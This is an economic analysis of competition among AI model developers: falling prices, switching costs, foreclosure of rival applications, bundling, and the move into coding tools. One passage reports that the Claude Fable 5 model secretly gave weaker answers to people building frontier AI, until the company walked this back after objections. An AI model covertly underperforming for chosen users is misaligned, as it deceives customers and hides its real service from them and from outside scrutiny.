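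The same study's demand model allows a rough estimate of the effect on market shares. A group of free services, small models and others without benchmark scores stands in for open-weight models, and it had a 19% share in spring 2026. If that group gained 0.39 standard deviations and prices stayed the same, its share would rise to about 41%. Proprietary developers' combined share would fall from 81% to 59%, then stop falling because nobody would still be improving. This split is crude, because the proprietary share includes paid open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

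Zhang and colleagues' own estimate is worse for the leaders. They estimate that if every proprietary developer stopped improving, each would go on losing share at a rate of 0.53 a year, leaving it with 59% of its former share after the first year. Accounting for the smaller gap of 2026 raises the rate to 1.09 and lowers the remaining share to 34%. But they assume that open-weight models would keep improving at the frontier's old pace, which could not continue for long if the whole field had levelled off.

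Constant improvement has been as important for open-weight developers as for the leaders. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-weight use on OpenRouter's marketplace in late 2024. A year later, no open-weight model had more than about a quarter. Newcomers such as MiniMax had gone from nothing to substantial use within three months, and models that developers rarely updated tended to lose share.

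A levelling-off would remove the need for constant updates, but it might also end funding for new open-weight models. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it makes its money from advertising, and not every company has such a business. Developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, however, so the best open-weight model released before progress stopped would stay available to anyone with the hardware to run it.

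Many tasks don't require expensive hardware to run a capable model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. Epoch AI concludes that a company would struggle to maintain an advantage with models of fixed ability and would have to compete on other services.

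### Falling costs and price competition

The cost of using models is falling even faster than the cost of training them. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. From 2023 that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice exam in advanced science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

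In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that this decline helps the leading developers as well as their rivals, since their models also become cheaper to run at any given level of ability. This is one reason he considers the threat from open models smaller than it looks. Falling costs can also make customers less inclined to leave. Suppose a task costs $1 on a proprietary model and 13 cents on an equally good open-weight one, the typical discount found in 2025. If both prices fell 13-fold, to about 8 cents and 1 cent, the saving on each task would drop from 87 cents to 7 cents, and a customer with a fixed amount of work would have much less to gain by switching.

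The developers might still earn less. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of quality on OpenRouter fell by 71% a year, but the average price that customers paid per token fell by only 17%, because they kept moving to more capable models. If progress levelled off, customers would have no better models to move to, so more of the fall in costs would show up in lower bills. Developers' revenue would then depend on whether customers found enough new work for the models.

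Prices have also fallen sharply when a developer lost its monopoly on a particular ability. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, the first widely used "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. DeepSeek released a rival model, R1, in early 2025 at 55 cents. Du takes the 96% difference as evidence that o1's price reflected market power instead of cost. By the next quarter, OpenAI was selling its more capable o3 for $10. Du also finds that prices fell steadily for cheap and mid-range models but showed no clear trend for the most expensive ones. The sample is only 62 prices, but the pattern fits a market in which developers can charge a lot for abilities that nobody else offers yet. If progress levelled off, they would run out of such abilities.

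Prices need not fall to running costs, as they do in the Bertrand example, because customers don't regard models as identical. In early 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google charged $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, and Gemini scored 72.9%. Yet Fradkin found that two popular coding tools on OpenRouter used Sonnet more. Programmers may have valued something that the benchmark didn't measure, or the tools may have worked better with Sonnet. Differences in quality that benchmarks don't measure could persist if progress levelled off, although rivals would have more time to copy them.

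### Switching costs, distribution and private data

When models are equally good, the only reason to switch is to save money, so even a modest switching cost can keep a customer from leaving. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model and would need to spend $200,000 to test a new one and adapt its software. If a rival charges 10% less, switching saves the company $100,000 a year, so it takes two years to recover the cost. A company that spends $10 million a year and faces the same switching cost recovers it in less than three months. Developers would therefore have the most power over small customers and over large ones whose switching costs grow with their size, such as a bank that must approve a new supplier for each of its systems.

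On OpenRouter, at least, switching is easy. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the eventual switching after a change in the available models happens within five and a half weeks. A new frontier version typically joined an application's ten most-used models within a week of arriving on the marketplace. But those customers were switching to a better model. Nobody has yet observed how many would switch to an equally good model at a slightly lower price.

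Distribution could protect a developer for longer. Goldstein and Salib report that ChatGPT had more than 900 million users in early 2026. Many people stay with a product out of habit, and Korinek and Vipra observe that a flat monthly fee reinforces this by discouraging them from paying for a second service. Google and Microsoft can also put their models into email and office software that people already use. This advantage belongs to whoever controls the product, so it would not necessarily go to the developer with the best model. Developers without such a product have a strong reason to build or buy one.

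Private data look like a weaker defence. More users bring more data, but each extra piece may add less than the one before, which would let a smaller rival catch up. Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matter much less than they did because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in simulated environments and learns from the attempts that succeed. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a law-review article on the website of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, also concludes that regulators have overstated the data advantages of large platforms.

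Developers still have private assets after the shift to reinforcement learning, since they can keep their simulated environments secret as easily as their data. These environments are most useful where software can check the answer. Where it can't, as in legal advice or business strategy, records of what experts accepted and corrected may still be valuable. But many of those records belong to customers. Korinek and Vipra point out that a manufacturer holds the production records that would make a model most useful in its own factory, and it can use them to adapt any supplier's model.

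### A financial shake-out

A levelling-off could also bankrupt some developers, because they have ordered computing power expecting rapid growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The 2026 spending was almost 60% of its revenue for the quarter. If competition had cut its prices by 40% and its customers had bought no more, its revenue would barely have covered the computing bill.

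Anthropic has made even larger commitments for the future, promising to spend $895.4 billion by 2045. That averages about $47 billion a year, although the payments need not be even. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The company could meet the average payment at its present size, but it would have little left for staff and other costs if prices fell sharply.

However, a levelling-off would let developers spend less on research. In 2025, OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and $8.0 billion on running its models, according to Epoch AI figures that Zhang and colleagues use. Each new model would also earn money for longer. If versions kept losing share at the current rate and the market didn't grow, a version's lifetime revenue would be worth only 0.4 years of sales at its early peak. If a version kept its share for five years, its revenue would be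 worth nearly four years of those sales, discounting at 10% a year. The change would rescue a developer only if it could get out of computing contracts it no longer needed and competition left it a reasonable profit on each sale.

Investors were already nervous in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and new political obstacles to data centres. Yet Anthropic carried out its record share sale that month, so investors were still willing to fund a developer with fast-growing revenue. OpenAI, which was losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue, would be more exposed if investors lost patience.

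Some smaller developers have already dropped out. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra believe that the rising cost of competing at the frontier played a large part in these decisions. If more developers dropped out, Google would have an advantage because its profits from search and advertising could support its models through several bad years.

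The data centres would outlast the companies that went bankrupt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. A new owner that bought one cheaply from creditors could charge much less for computing. If the buyers were independent companies, cheap computing would help new developers and the firms that host open-weight models. If they were Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the purchases would increase the power of companies that already supply the surviving developers and compete with them.

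### Which conditions favour which outcome

The leading developers would lose most of their advantage if all developers' models levelled off at about the same capability and customers could switch between them easily. Switching is already nearly that easy for programming on OpenRouter. Once open-weight models matched the leaders' models for this work, developers would have trouble charging much more than the cost of running a model, and most of the benefit would go to customers.

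Several developers could instead keep their customers and healthy profits if their models still differed in ways buyers cared about, or if switching would cost buyers more than it saved. This seems most likely among large organisations that test their suppliers carefully, and among people who use whatever chatbot or office software they already have.

For one or two companies to dominate, the other strong developers would probably have to leave the market before open-weight models caught up. The survivors would also need lasting protection, such as control of popular software or computing power, because high profits would otherwise attract new entrants. Even then, they could not charge much for work that a free model did equally well.

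The leaders could also keep their advantage if the followers levelled off first. That might happen if the best models depended on secret methods, or on more computing power than anyone else could afford. If buyers responded to a lead as strongly as buyers on OpenRouter are estimated to, a developer that stayed half a standard deviation ahead would have about four times the market share of an equally priced rival. It would keep that lead without improving its model again.

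## How could a model developer take over software and service markets?

A model developer could take over a software market by selling a better or cheaper application than anyone else, or by using its control of the model to weaken competing applications. It would have a strong reason to try if models became interchangeable, because competition would then push down the price of model access. The Brookings commentary *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar's argument that developers would need revenue from applications to justify their spending on data centres.

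### Selling its own application

A developer that sells its own application doesn't have to pay anyone else for the model, but this advantage is reduced by the fees it loses when it takes customers from independent companies that use its model. Suppose the model costs almost nothing to run, the developer charges independent companies $10 a month per customer for it, and the rest of the application costs $10 a month to provide. An independent company must charge at least $20, while the developer could charge $10 and cover its costs. But if the developer takes a customer from the independent company at that price, it makes nothing on the application and loses $10 in model fees. It gains only if it can charge more than $20, provide the application more cheaply, or attract customers who would not otherwise have used its model.

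A developer may well take over a software or service market by making a better product. Its engineers can change the model and the application together, and customers deal with one supplier when something breaks. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper generally sceptical of early intervention in AI markets, accepts that integration can harm competition but argues that it can also improve quality and lower transaction costs. Anthropic's coding application, Claude Code, gave programmers a popular alternative to Cursor, an independent application built largely on Anthropic's models.

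Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, compare this benefit with the loss of choice between models. In their theoretical model, a company adapts a developer's AI model for its users over two periods, and a rival developer appears in the second. The company's best level of adaptation in the first period, which also sets the quality of the application, is:

*A* = (1 + *o*)(*r* − *w*) / 2*c*

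Here *o* is the openness of the AI model, *r* is revenue per unit of use, *w* is the developer's fee and *c* is the cost of adaptation. One of their examples uses *r* = 5, *w* = 2.5, *c* = 1 and *o* = 1.5, which gives a quality of 3.1. If the two companies merge, the fee disappears and quality doubles to 6.25.

The second period can reverse the gain. The rival charges only 0.5, and its model is easy to adapt because the first developer's published tools work with it. An independent company would switch and reach a quality of 14.1. The merged company uses only its own model, so its quality stays at 6.25 if its earlier experience doesn't help. That experience can make up the difference by lowering the cost of adapting the same model again. Xu and colleagues call the strength of this effect *k*. With the values above, their equations imply that users gain from the merger overall once *k*, which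 can be at most 0.27, exceeds about 0.17.

The comparison assumes that the two developers' models are equally capable. It favours integration more if the merged company is allowed to use the rival's model for some of its work. Xu and colleagues find that such a company would use the rival's model whenever it was more profitable, and that users would benefit.

### Cutting off or slowing rival applications

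A developer that competes with its own customers could also refuse to supply them. Suppose a rival application has 100 customers, each of whom brings the developer $10 a month in model fees, while each customer of the developer's own application brings $30, both after running costs. The rival's customers are worth $1,000 a month to the developer before the cut-off. If 20 of them come over, the developer receives $600 and has lost money. If 34 come over, it receives $1,020. A cut-off therefore pays only if:

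share of the rival's customers who come over > 10 / 30, or about 33%

The developer loses the fees from all 100 customers, including those who stay with the rival after it moves to another model. If the rival finds a good replacement and keeps 90 customers, at most ten can switch to the developer, and the developer is at least $700 a month worse off.

A cut-off may also frighten other application makers that buy from the developer. If they have 1,000 customers between them and move 5% of their use elsewhere, the developer loses another $500 a month. It then needs to win over half of the rival's customers instead of a third.

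Slowing a rival's service can be profitable even when cutting it off completely would not be, because the developer keeps collecting fees for the customers who stay with the rival. Suppose the worse service drives away 20 of the rival's 100 customers, and ten of them switch to the developer's application. The developer loses $200 in fees and gains $300 from its new customers. But if the rival notices and changes supplier, the developer loses the remaining fees too, so this works best when the rival can't detect the slowdown.

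Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this trade-off into a formal model. The quality of an application depends on the service it gets from the AI model, *q*, and on the application maker's own effort, *e*:

*Q* = α*q* + (1 − α)*e*

Service includes speed, reliability and the amount of text that the AI model can handle at once, and α is how much it matters to users. The developer chooses the service for its own application and for its rivals' applications. The gap between them is:

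(1/γ) × {α*m**s*₀[(1 − *s*₀) + *s*] − *p*ρη/*q*}

The first term in the braces is the profit from winning customers. It depends on the developer's profit margin on its application (*m*), its market share (*s*₀), and each rival's share (*s*). The second term is the loss of access fees. It depends on the fee (*p*), the chance that a rival is buying access (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to service (η), and the service that rivals receive (*q*). The remaining symbol, γ, is the cost of providing good service. The developer treats rivals worse when the first term is larger, so it has more reason to discriminate when its own application is very profitable. It has less reason when access fees are high or rivals leave easily.

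On this basis Besanson estimates gaps of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer products, on a scale of 0 to 1. Anthropic's gap is small because about 80% of its revenue came from enterprises and its API, so it would have the most fees to lose. Besanson presents the figures as rough comparisons based partly on judgement, but they may not be reliable even as that. With the values listed for Google (α = 0.8, *m* = 0.4, γ = 1 and 20 equal rivals), the first term cannot exceed 0.084 and the second cannot fall below 0.0375, so the gap cannot be more than 0.05, well below the estimate of 0.27. The formula helps show what affects the incentive, but it doesn't support the published estimates.

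In the formal model, rivals also pay a flat fee for access. In practice, application makers usually pay per use, so a developer starts losing revenue as soon as a rival's customers use its application less, even if the rival never leaves.

### Why alternative suppliers matter

Besanson's model has only one AI developer. A single number, η, covers rivals that go out of business, switch to another developer or split their work between several. Besanson defends this simplification as a first approximation because many companies build their products around one model's features and find it hard to leave. But he acknowledges that foreclosure is less attractive where request-routing software lets companies change models easily.

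In March 2026, application makers could choose among several model suppliers. Brookings judged Anthropic's Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 to be equally capable bases for a coding application, and reported that GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, had similar coding abilities at a much lower price. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell their own coding applications, so all three might refuse to supply the same competitor, but that competitor could still use an open-weight model.

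A levelling-off would make foreclosure more tempting but less likely to work. Suppose competition cut the developer's model fees from $10 to $3 per customer, while its own application still earned $30. Cutting off a rival application would then become profitable once more than 10% of the rival's customers switched to the developer's application. But the same competition would also give the rival several equally good models to choose from, so perhaps fewer than 10% would leave. Foreclosure would remain a danger mainly for applications that are expensive to move to another model.

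A patient developer could create that dependence deliberately. In an extension Besanson calls "open early, closed late", the developer treats application makers well until they have built their products around its model, then gives them worse service. The cost of switching limits how much worse the service can get. If an application maker would earn $10 million a year with another supplier but would have to spend $3 million to switch, the developer can reduce the application maker's profit that year to just over $7 million without losing it as a customer.

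Outsiders would have trouble proving this had happened. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, some programmers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse and suspected the company of diverting computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a shortage of capacity or a change in customers' workloads could produce the same pattern. A fair test would require sending identical requests through the developer's own application and its API over several months, but the application may have extra instructions and tools that make even this comparison difficult.

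### Contract terms and actual cut-offs

Anthropic's contract gives it broad power to refuse competitors. As of November 2026, its *Commercial Terms of Service* let customers use its models to power their own products, but customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", train competing models or resell access without approval. Anthropic can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, and can suspend a customer sooner if it reasonably believes the customer has broken these restrictions.

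The permission to build on Claude and the ban on competing with Anthropic can conflict when Anthropic enters a new market. A company might build a legal-research application on Claude and become a competitor only when Anthropic releases its own legal tools. Brookings interprets the ban as covering such applications.

The spring 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google's terms were narrower. OpenAI's services agreement barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also barred the development of competing models. Brookings writes that all three developers have explicit policies that let them disconnect competing application makers, but OpenAI's and Google's wording doesn't go that far.

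Anthropic has cut off at least three companies, according to Brookings:

- **Windsurf**, a start-up with a coding application built on Claude, lost access in 2025 when OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic's chief science officer said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also promoting Claude Code to the same customers at the time.
- **OpenAI** lost access in August 2025. Anthropic said that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety.
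- **xAI** lost access in January 2026. Its staff had been using Claude through Cursor while they trained and tested their own model.

OpenAI and xAI are competing model developers, so their cases are weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a company that only makes applications. Windsurf is closer to such a company, but its planned sale to OpenAI gave Anthropic a separate reason to cut it off. Cursor is a more direct test, and it was still offering Claude when Anthropic blocked xAI. Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than competing applications. The cut-offs do show that an application maker can lose its model supplier because of who buys it or wants to buy it.

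### Keeping the best model for itself

A developer could also give its own application a new model several months before anyone else. This is profitable if the new model is clearly better, customers switch quickly, and the application gains more than the developer loses by delaying sales to everyone else. Customers do switch quickly in programming, where users move to better models within weeks. Anthropic does not appear to have used this approach with its ordinary releases. Besanson records that the company offered Opus 4.7 to all paying customers at the same time. After AI progress levelled off, there would be few new models to delay, but a developer could still keep its strongest existing model for selected customers.

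In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, because it considered the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities too dangerous for general release. Besanson puts the number of partners at about 12, and estimates that Opus 4.7 was 25 to 40% less capable than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests.

Such a restriction can protect the public and still distort competition. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a cybersecurity company with access to the stronger model could find flaws that an excluded competitor would miss. Besanson therefore weighs the loss of competition against external harm, meaning damage to people other than the developer and its customers. If general release would cause $10 billion of expected damage and the restriction prevented 80% of it, the restriction would be worthwhile even if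 it cost excluded customers $3 billion. If the restriction prevented almost none of the damage, it would have the same effect as foreclosure.

In this case there is some evidence that safety was the real reason. Anthropic published the programme's purpose, included its competitors Google and Microsoft among the partners, and promised a wider release once it had suitable safeguards. A company trying to handicap its competitors would have had little reason to give access to two of the largest.

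Besanson argues that the profits from withholding a model can last as long as the developer chooses, because competition between ordinary models does not erode them. This depends on no other developer releasing an equally strong model, which customers could buy instead. Developers' past leads have shrunk substantially within a year or two.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of this class in two versions. According to its system card, Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while access to Claude Mythos 5 was restricted. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. Most customers therefore got nearly the full model, and the restrictions mattered mainly to those whose work resembled the blocked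 uses. Anthropic kept the two versions for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for those models.

Fable 5 also had a safeguard with a more obvious commercial benefit. It secretly weakened the model's answers to people developing frontier AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that recent models could speed up their own development and that customers who used Claude to build competing models were already breaking the terms of service. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect 0.03% of traffic.

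Researchers objected immediately, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Within about a day of the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. It kept the limits, but the model would now openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8.

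The measure was aimed at model developers, not application makers, but Anthropic was able to give selected customers worse answers without their knowledge. A developer would need the same ability to slow a competing application unnoticed. The public learned of the measure because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page document, and a developer that wanted to harm competitors would have no reason to publish such a description.

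### Bundling and customers' data

Companies with popular products can add an AI assistant to them at little or no extra charge, as Meta has done with WhatsApp. Suppose 100 customers pay $30 a month for office software, and its maker raises the price to $35 and adds an assistant that costs $2 per customer to run. The maker earns more than before if nine or fewer customers leave. An independent company that charges $20 for its own assistant must convince people that it is worth $20 more than the one they already have.

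Bundling an AI assistant with an existing product is profitable when customers need the product and consider the assistant good enough. If AI progress levelled off, more customers would consider it good enough, because it would no longer fall behind competing assistants. This would help Google and Microsoft most, since they have their own office suites and operating systems and Anthropic does not. Owners of popular products can also keep other assistants out. In October 2025, Meta barred companies whose main product is an AI assistant from WhatsApp's service for businesses, according to ICLE's account of an Italian competition case.

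A developer without such a product can bundle its application with the use of its model. For $100 a month, it might offer heavy users as much computing as an independent company would have to buy for $300. The independent company could not match that price with the same model. The developer would lose money on any user whose requests cost it more than $100 to process, so the offer pays only if most subscribers use much less or if it brings in more profitable business later.

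Developers could also learn from their customers which applications to build, though their contracts limit how they can use customer data. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it from training models on customers' requests and the answers they receive, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids this unless the customer agrees. But a developer can see from its sales, without reading any requests, that its coding customers are buying twice as much as they did six months ago, for example. It can use this information to choose which market to enter, though it still has to make a better product there. The information is useful if it is hard to get elsewhere, but the growth of a popular application is usually public.

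### Becoming the way people reach other software

An AI agent could become the main program people use, with other companies' software running in the background. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents since mid-2026. If most people shopped and booked travel through one or two of these agents, their owners could charge sellers high commissions or favour companies that paid for priority. Colville believes existing technology companies have a large advantage because they can connect their assistants to their own products, 29 in Google's case and 18 in Microsoft's.

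The owner of an agent would also have to choose between its own services and other companies'. Choosing its own because it earns more from them is a form of self-preferencing, in which a platform owner favors its own products over competitors'. In Besanson's analysis, this bias grows as the owner's services become more profitable and as users give the choice less attention. Competition can restrain the bias. For example, by March 2026, Microsoft had added Claude to its Copilot assistant alongside OpenAI's models, a move Besanson attributes partly to pressure from competing assistants.

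An agent's owner can charge high commissions only to sellers that have no other good way to reach their customers. Suppose a shop makes 20% on each sale before paying a 10% commission. If it refuses to pay, it loses some of those sales but keeps the full 20% on the rest. It should therefore pay only if refusing would lose it more than half of the customers who come through the agent. A famous shop could probably refuse, but a small one that customers find only through the agent could not.

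Other companies must also let the agent into their systems. Many have done so. ICLE reports that people can use Booking.com, Spotify and other services inside ChatGPT, and buy products from Etsy and Walmart there. Amazon has resisted, suing the AI company Perplexity over an agent that allegedly entered customers' accounts while posing as a human visitor. ICLE also doubts that one assistant will win everywhere, since network effects are weak and new companies keep entering the market. Those are good reasons to expect several agents at first, but an agent that knows a person's calendar, payment details and habits could be hard to replace.

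### Buying companies and selling finished work

A developer can enter a market quickly by buying an application that already has customers. It then has to decide whether to switch the application to its own model. Suppose each customer pays $30 a month, of which $10 goes to another developer for its model, and the buyer could run its own model for $4. Ignoring other costs, switching would leave the buyer with $26 per customer instead of $20. It would be profitable as long as fewer than 23% of customers left because they preferred the old model (20/26 = 0.77). The buyer may have to switch anyway if the other developer withdraws its model, as happened when Windsurf lost Claude. A purchase is therefore more attractive if the buyer's own model is already good enough, which would be more common after AI progress levelled off. Competition authorities can block a purchase, but they have less control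 over a developer that builds the same application itself.

Finally, a developer could sell finished work, such as a reviewed contract or a completed tax return, and compete with law firms and accountants as well as their software suppliers. Customers pay much more for these services than for software, but they also expect the seller to answer for mistakes. Anthropic's current commercial terms instead make customers responsible for checking the output and generally limit the company's liability to the fees they paid over the previous 12 months.

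The cost of mistakes could decide whether the business is profitable. Suppose a contract review sells for $500 and costs $5 in computing and $100 for a lawyer to check the result, leaving $395. If a serious error costs $20,000, the service breaks even at an error rate of about 2% ($395/$20,000). At 1% it earns $195 per review, and at 3% it loses $205. Developers would therefore do best where software can catch most errors cheaply. If models never became reliable at work that requires judgement, developers would have to employ many of the same experts as the firms they hoped to replace. Those firms could buy similar models and already have the clients.

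## How far have model developers moved into software and services?

Model developers have taken most of the market for AI coding tools. Established companies still lead in several other kinds of business software. In services, model developers mostly supply tools to the firms that do the work.

### The market for coding tools

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, opened this market in 2021 with Copilot, which used an OpenAI model to suggest the next few lines of a program. Cursor later grew quickly, relying mainly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In *马斯克的猎物，Cursor的宿命* ("Musk's prey, Cursor's fate"), 宋 (2026) puts Cursor's annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) at $100 million in January 2025 and more than $1 billion by October.

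Anthropic began competing with Cursor in February 2025, when it launched Claude Code. A programmer describes a task, and Claude Code edits the files, runs the tests and corrects its own mistakes. Cursor had once supplied 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee's account relayed by 鲍 in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* ("The road travelled by Cursor, AI coding's rising star"). Anthropic executives had reportedly assured Cursor that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major product. Techmeme's *A profile of Cursor* traces that report to a single source who spoke to Business Insider.

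By February 2026 Claude Code had annualised revenue of about $2.5 billion and Cursor had about $2 billion. By the end of April Claude Code had passed $10 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) ("Has Codex begun to strike back at Claude Code?"), while The Decoder's *SpaceX bets 60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* puts Cursor at $3 billion. Claude Code won most of the new spending, and some programmers cancelled Cursor to move to it, but Cursor's revenue still grew by half in about two months.

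Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* links Claude Code's rise to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a better model released in November 2025 that could carry a long programming task through to the end. But Cursor sold access to Anthropic's models too, so the model alone can't explain why customers preferred Claude Code. Cost probably also mattered, since Anthropic supplies its own model. 鲍 reports that Cursor had a negative gross margin, meaning that it spent more on serving its customers than they paid. Cursor later raised its prices, and Constantin's *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (2026) describes companies leaving as a result. Still, Cursor's losses may have come partly from charging too little in order to grow.

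In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive told staff that the company had to build its own model. It started from Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and called the result Composer. In April Cursor gave SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's xAI, an option to buy the company for $60 billion. SpaceX would have owed $10 billion if it had declined. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) predicted that SpaceX would use the option only if Cursor could train a model to rival those behind Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

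SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Cursor (2026) told customers that it would now have the computing power to build stronger models that cost less to run. SpaceX wanted Cursor's data as well as its customers. IBTimes Australia's *10 Reasons Why SpaceX Spent $60 Billion* quotes a filing in which SpaceX says it expects records of programmers' prompts and revisions to improve its Grok models. The purchase made the best-known independent coding company part of a model developer, after its suppliers had become its main competitors.

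Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimates that enterprise spending on developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in the year to September 2026. Spending on all other coding tools grew 2.9-fold, to $10 billion. The developers' share rose from about 22% to 71%. If the $10 billion includes Cursor, counting Cursor's $3 billion with the developers' agents would raise their share to 79%.

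No published accounts confirm the $24 billion. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, notes that Anthropic's share prospectus gives no up-to-date revenue for Claude Code. The last reported figure was just over $14 billion in June. If revenue then grew by 5% every four weeks, it would have reached about $16 billion in September. Codex and the other developers' agents would have to account for the remaining $8 billion. That is possible, but Codex's annualised revenue was only $1 billion in January.

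Codex was growing quickly. OpenAI reported 20 million weekly users in August, a count that appears to include people who use its agents for office work. 虎嗅网 reports that Codex grew by 20.8% and Claude Code by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, says in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that Codex does the same tasks more cheaply and that switching costs are minimal. Model developers as a group have taken over the coding market, but none of them has a secure position in it.

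Amplifying (2026) counted 225.8 million changes on GitHub that carried a coding agent's mark and attributed 83% of them to Claude Code. That share suggests a near-monopoly in public code, but the count mixes different units. It credits Codex only for pull requests, which are proposals that can each bundle many small changes. It also excludes private company code, where much of the money is.

Copilot's position depends even more on how it is measured. Knowledge Hub Media's *SpaceX Acquires Cursor for $60 Billion* repeats a third-hand claim that Copilot has 4.7 million subscribers and 42% of the market for paid coding tools. Menlo attributes only 4% of coding spending, or about $1.4 billion, to established software companies. If each subscriber paid $20 a month, Copilot would bring in $1.1 billion a year. It could have a large share of subscribers but a small share of spending, because agents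 that work for hours cost far more than a tool that completes lines of code.

### Where established software companies have held on

Menlo estimates that enterprises spent $77.3 billion on AI applications, including $34 billion on coding and $25 billion on chatbots. AI companies (model developers and AI start-ups combined) receive 96% of the coding spending. Established companies receive 91% of AI spending in information technology, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources.

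Menlo argues that agents do best where they can act, learn a workflow and verify the result. This explanation fits coding better than the other markets. An IT agent can check whether a repaired laptop connects to the network, and a data-science agent can run its query and inspect the output. If checkable results were enough, model developers should have done better in both markets.

Control of records explains more. A program is a set of text files, and its owner can give them to any coding tool. A company usually keeps its IT requests and equipment lists in software from a firm such as ServiceNow, and it may keep its sales data in a database run by Snowflake. An outside agent needs access to those systems, and the firms that run them can offer their own agents. The Information's *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn’t Over For Workday* says AI is unlikely to replace Workday, which stores records of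 employees and financial transactions, but may limit its growth. Human resources may be more open to newcomers than IT because some of the work, such as screening job applications, starts with documents from outside the company.

Mistakes also do more harm in some markets than in coding. A programmer can usually reject a bad change before anyone uses it, but a payroll error leaves people unpaid, and an agent that unfairly rejects job applicants can expose an employer to a lawsuit. Buyers therefore have reason to prefer a supplier whose security they have already checked and whose contract they have already negotiated. Connecting an agent to payroll, tax and banking systems also takes more work than setting up a coding agent, which needs little more than the files and permission to run commands.

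But developers may not have tried very hard yet to enter the IT market. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* cites Menlo's figures showing that enterprises spent $4 billion on AI for coding in 2025 and only $730 million on AI for IT. Developers had good reason to enter the larger market first, especially since their own programmers could test the product every day. Established companies' 91% share of the IT market is weak evidence that they could resist a serious attempt to enter it, because developers have mostly ignored that market.

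### The fall in software shares

Most business software is now "software as a service" (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet, usually for a monthly fee per user. In early February 2026, investors sold shares in software companies so heavily that the episode became known as the "SaaSpocalypse". Days earlier, Anthropic had released plug-ins that let its office agent, Cowork, handle legal, sales and finance tasks. Menlo attributes the sell-off to fears that AI would replace traditional software.

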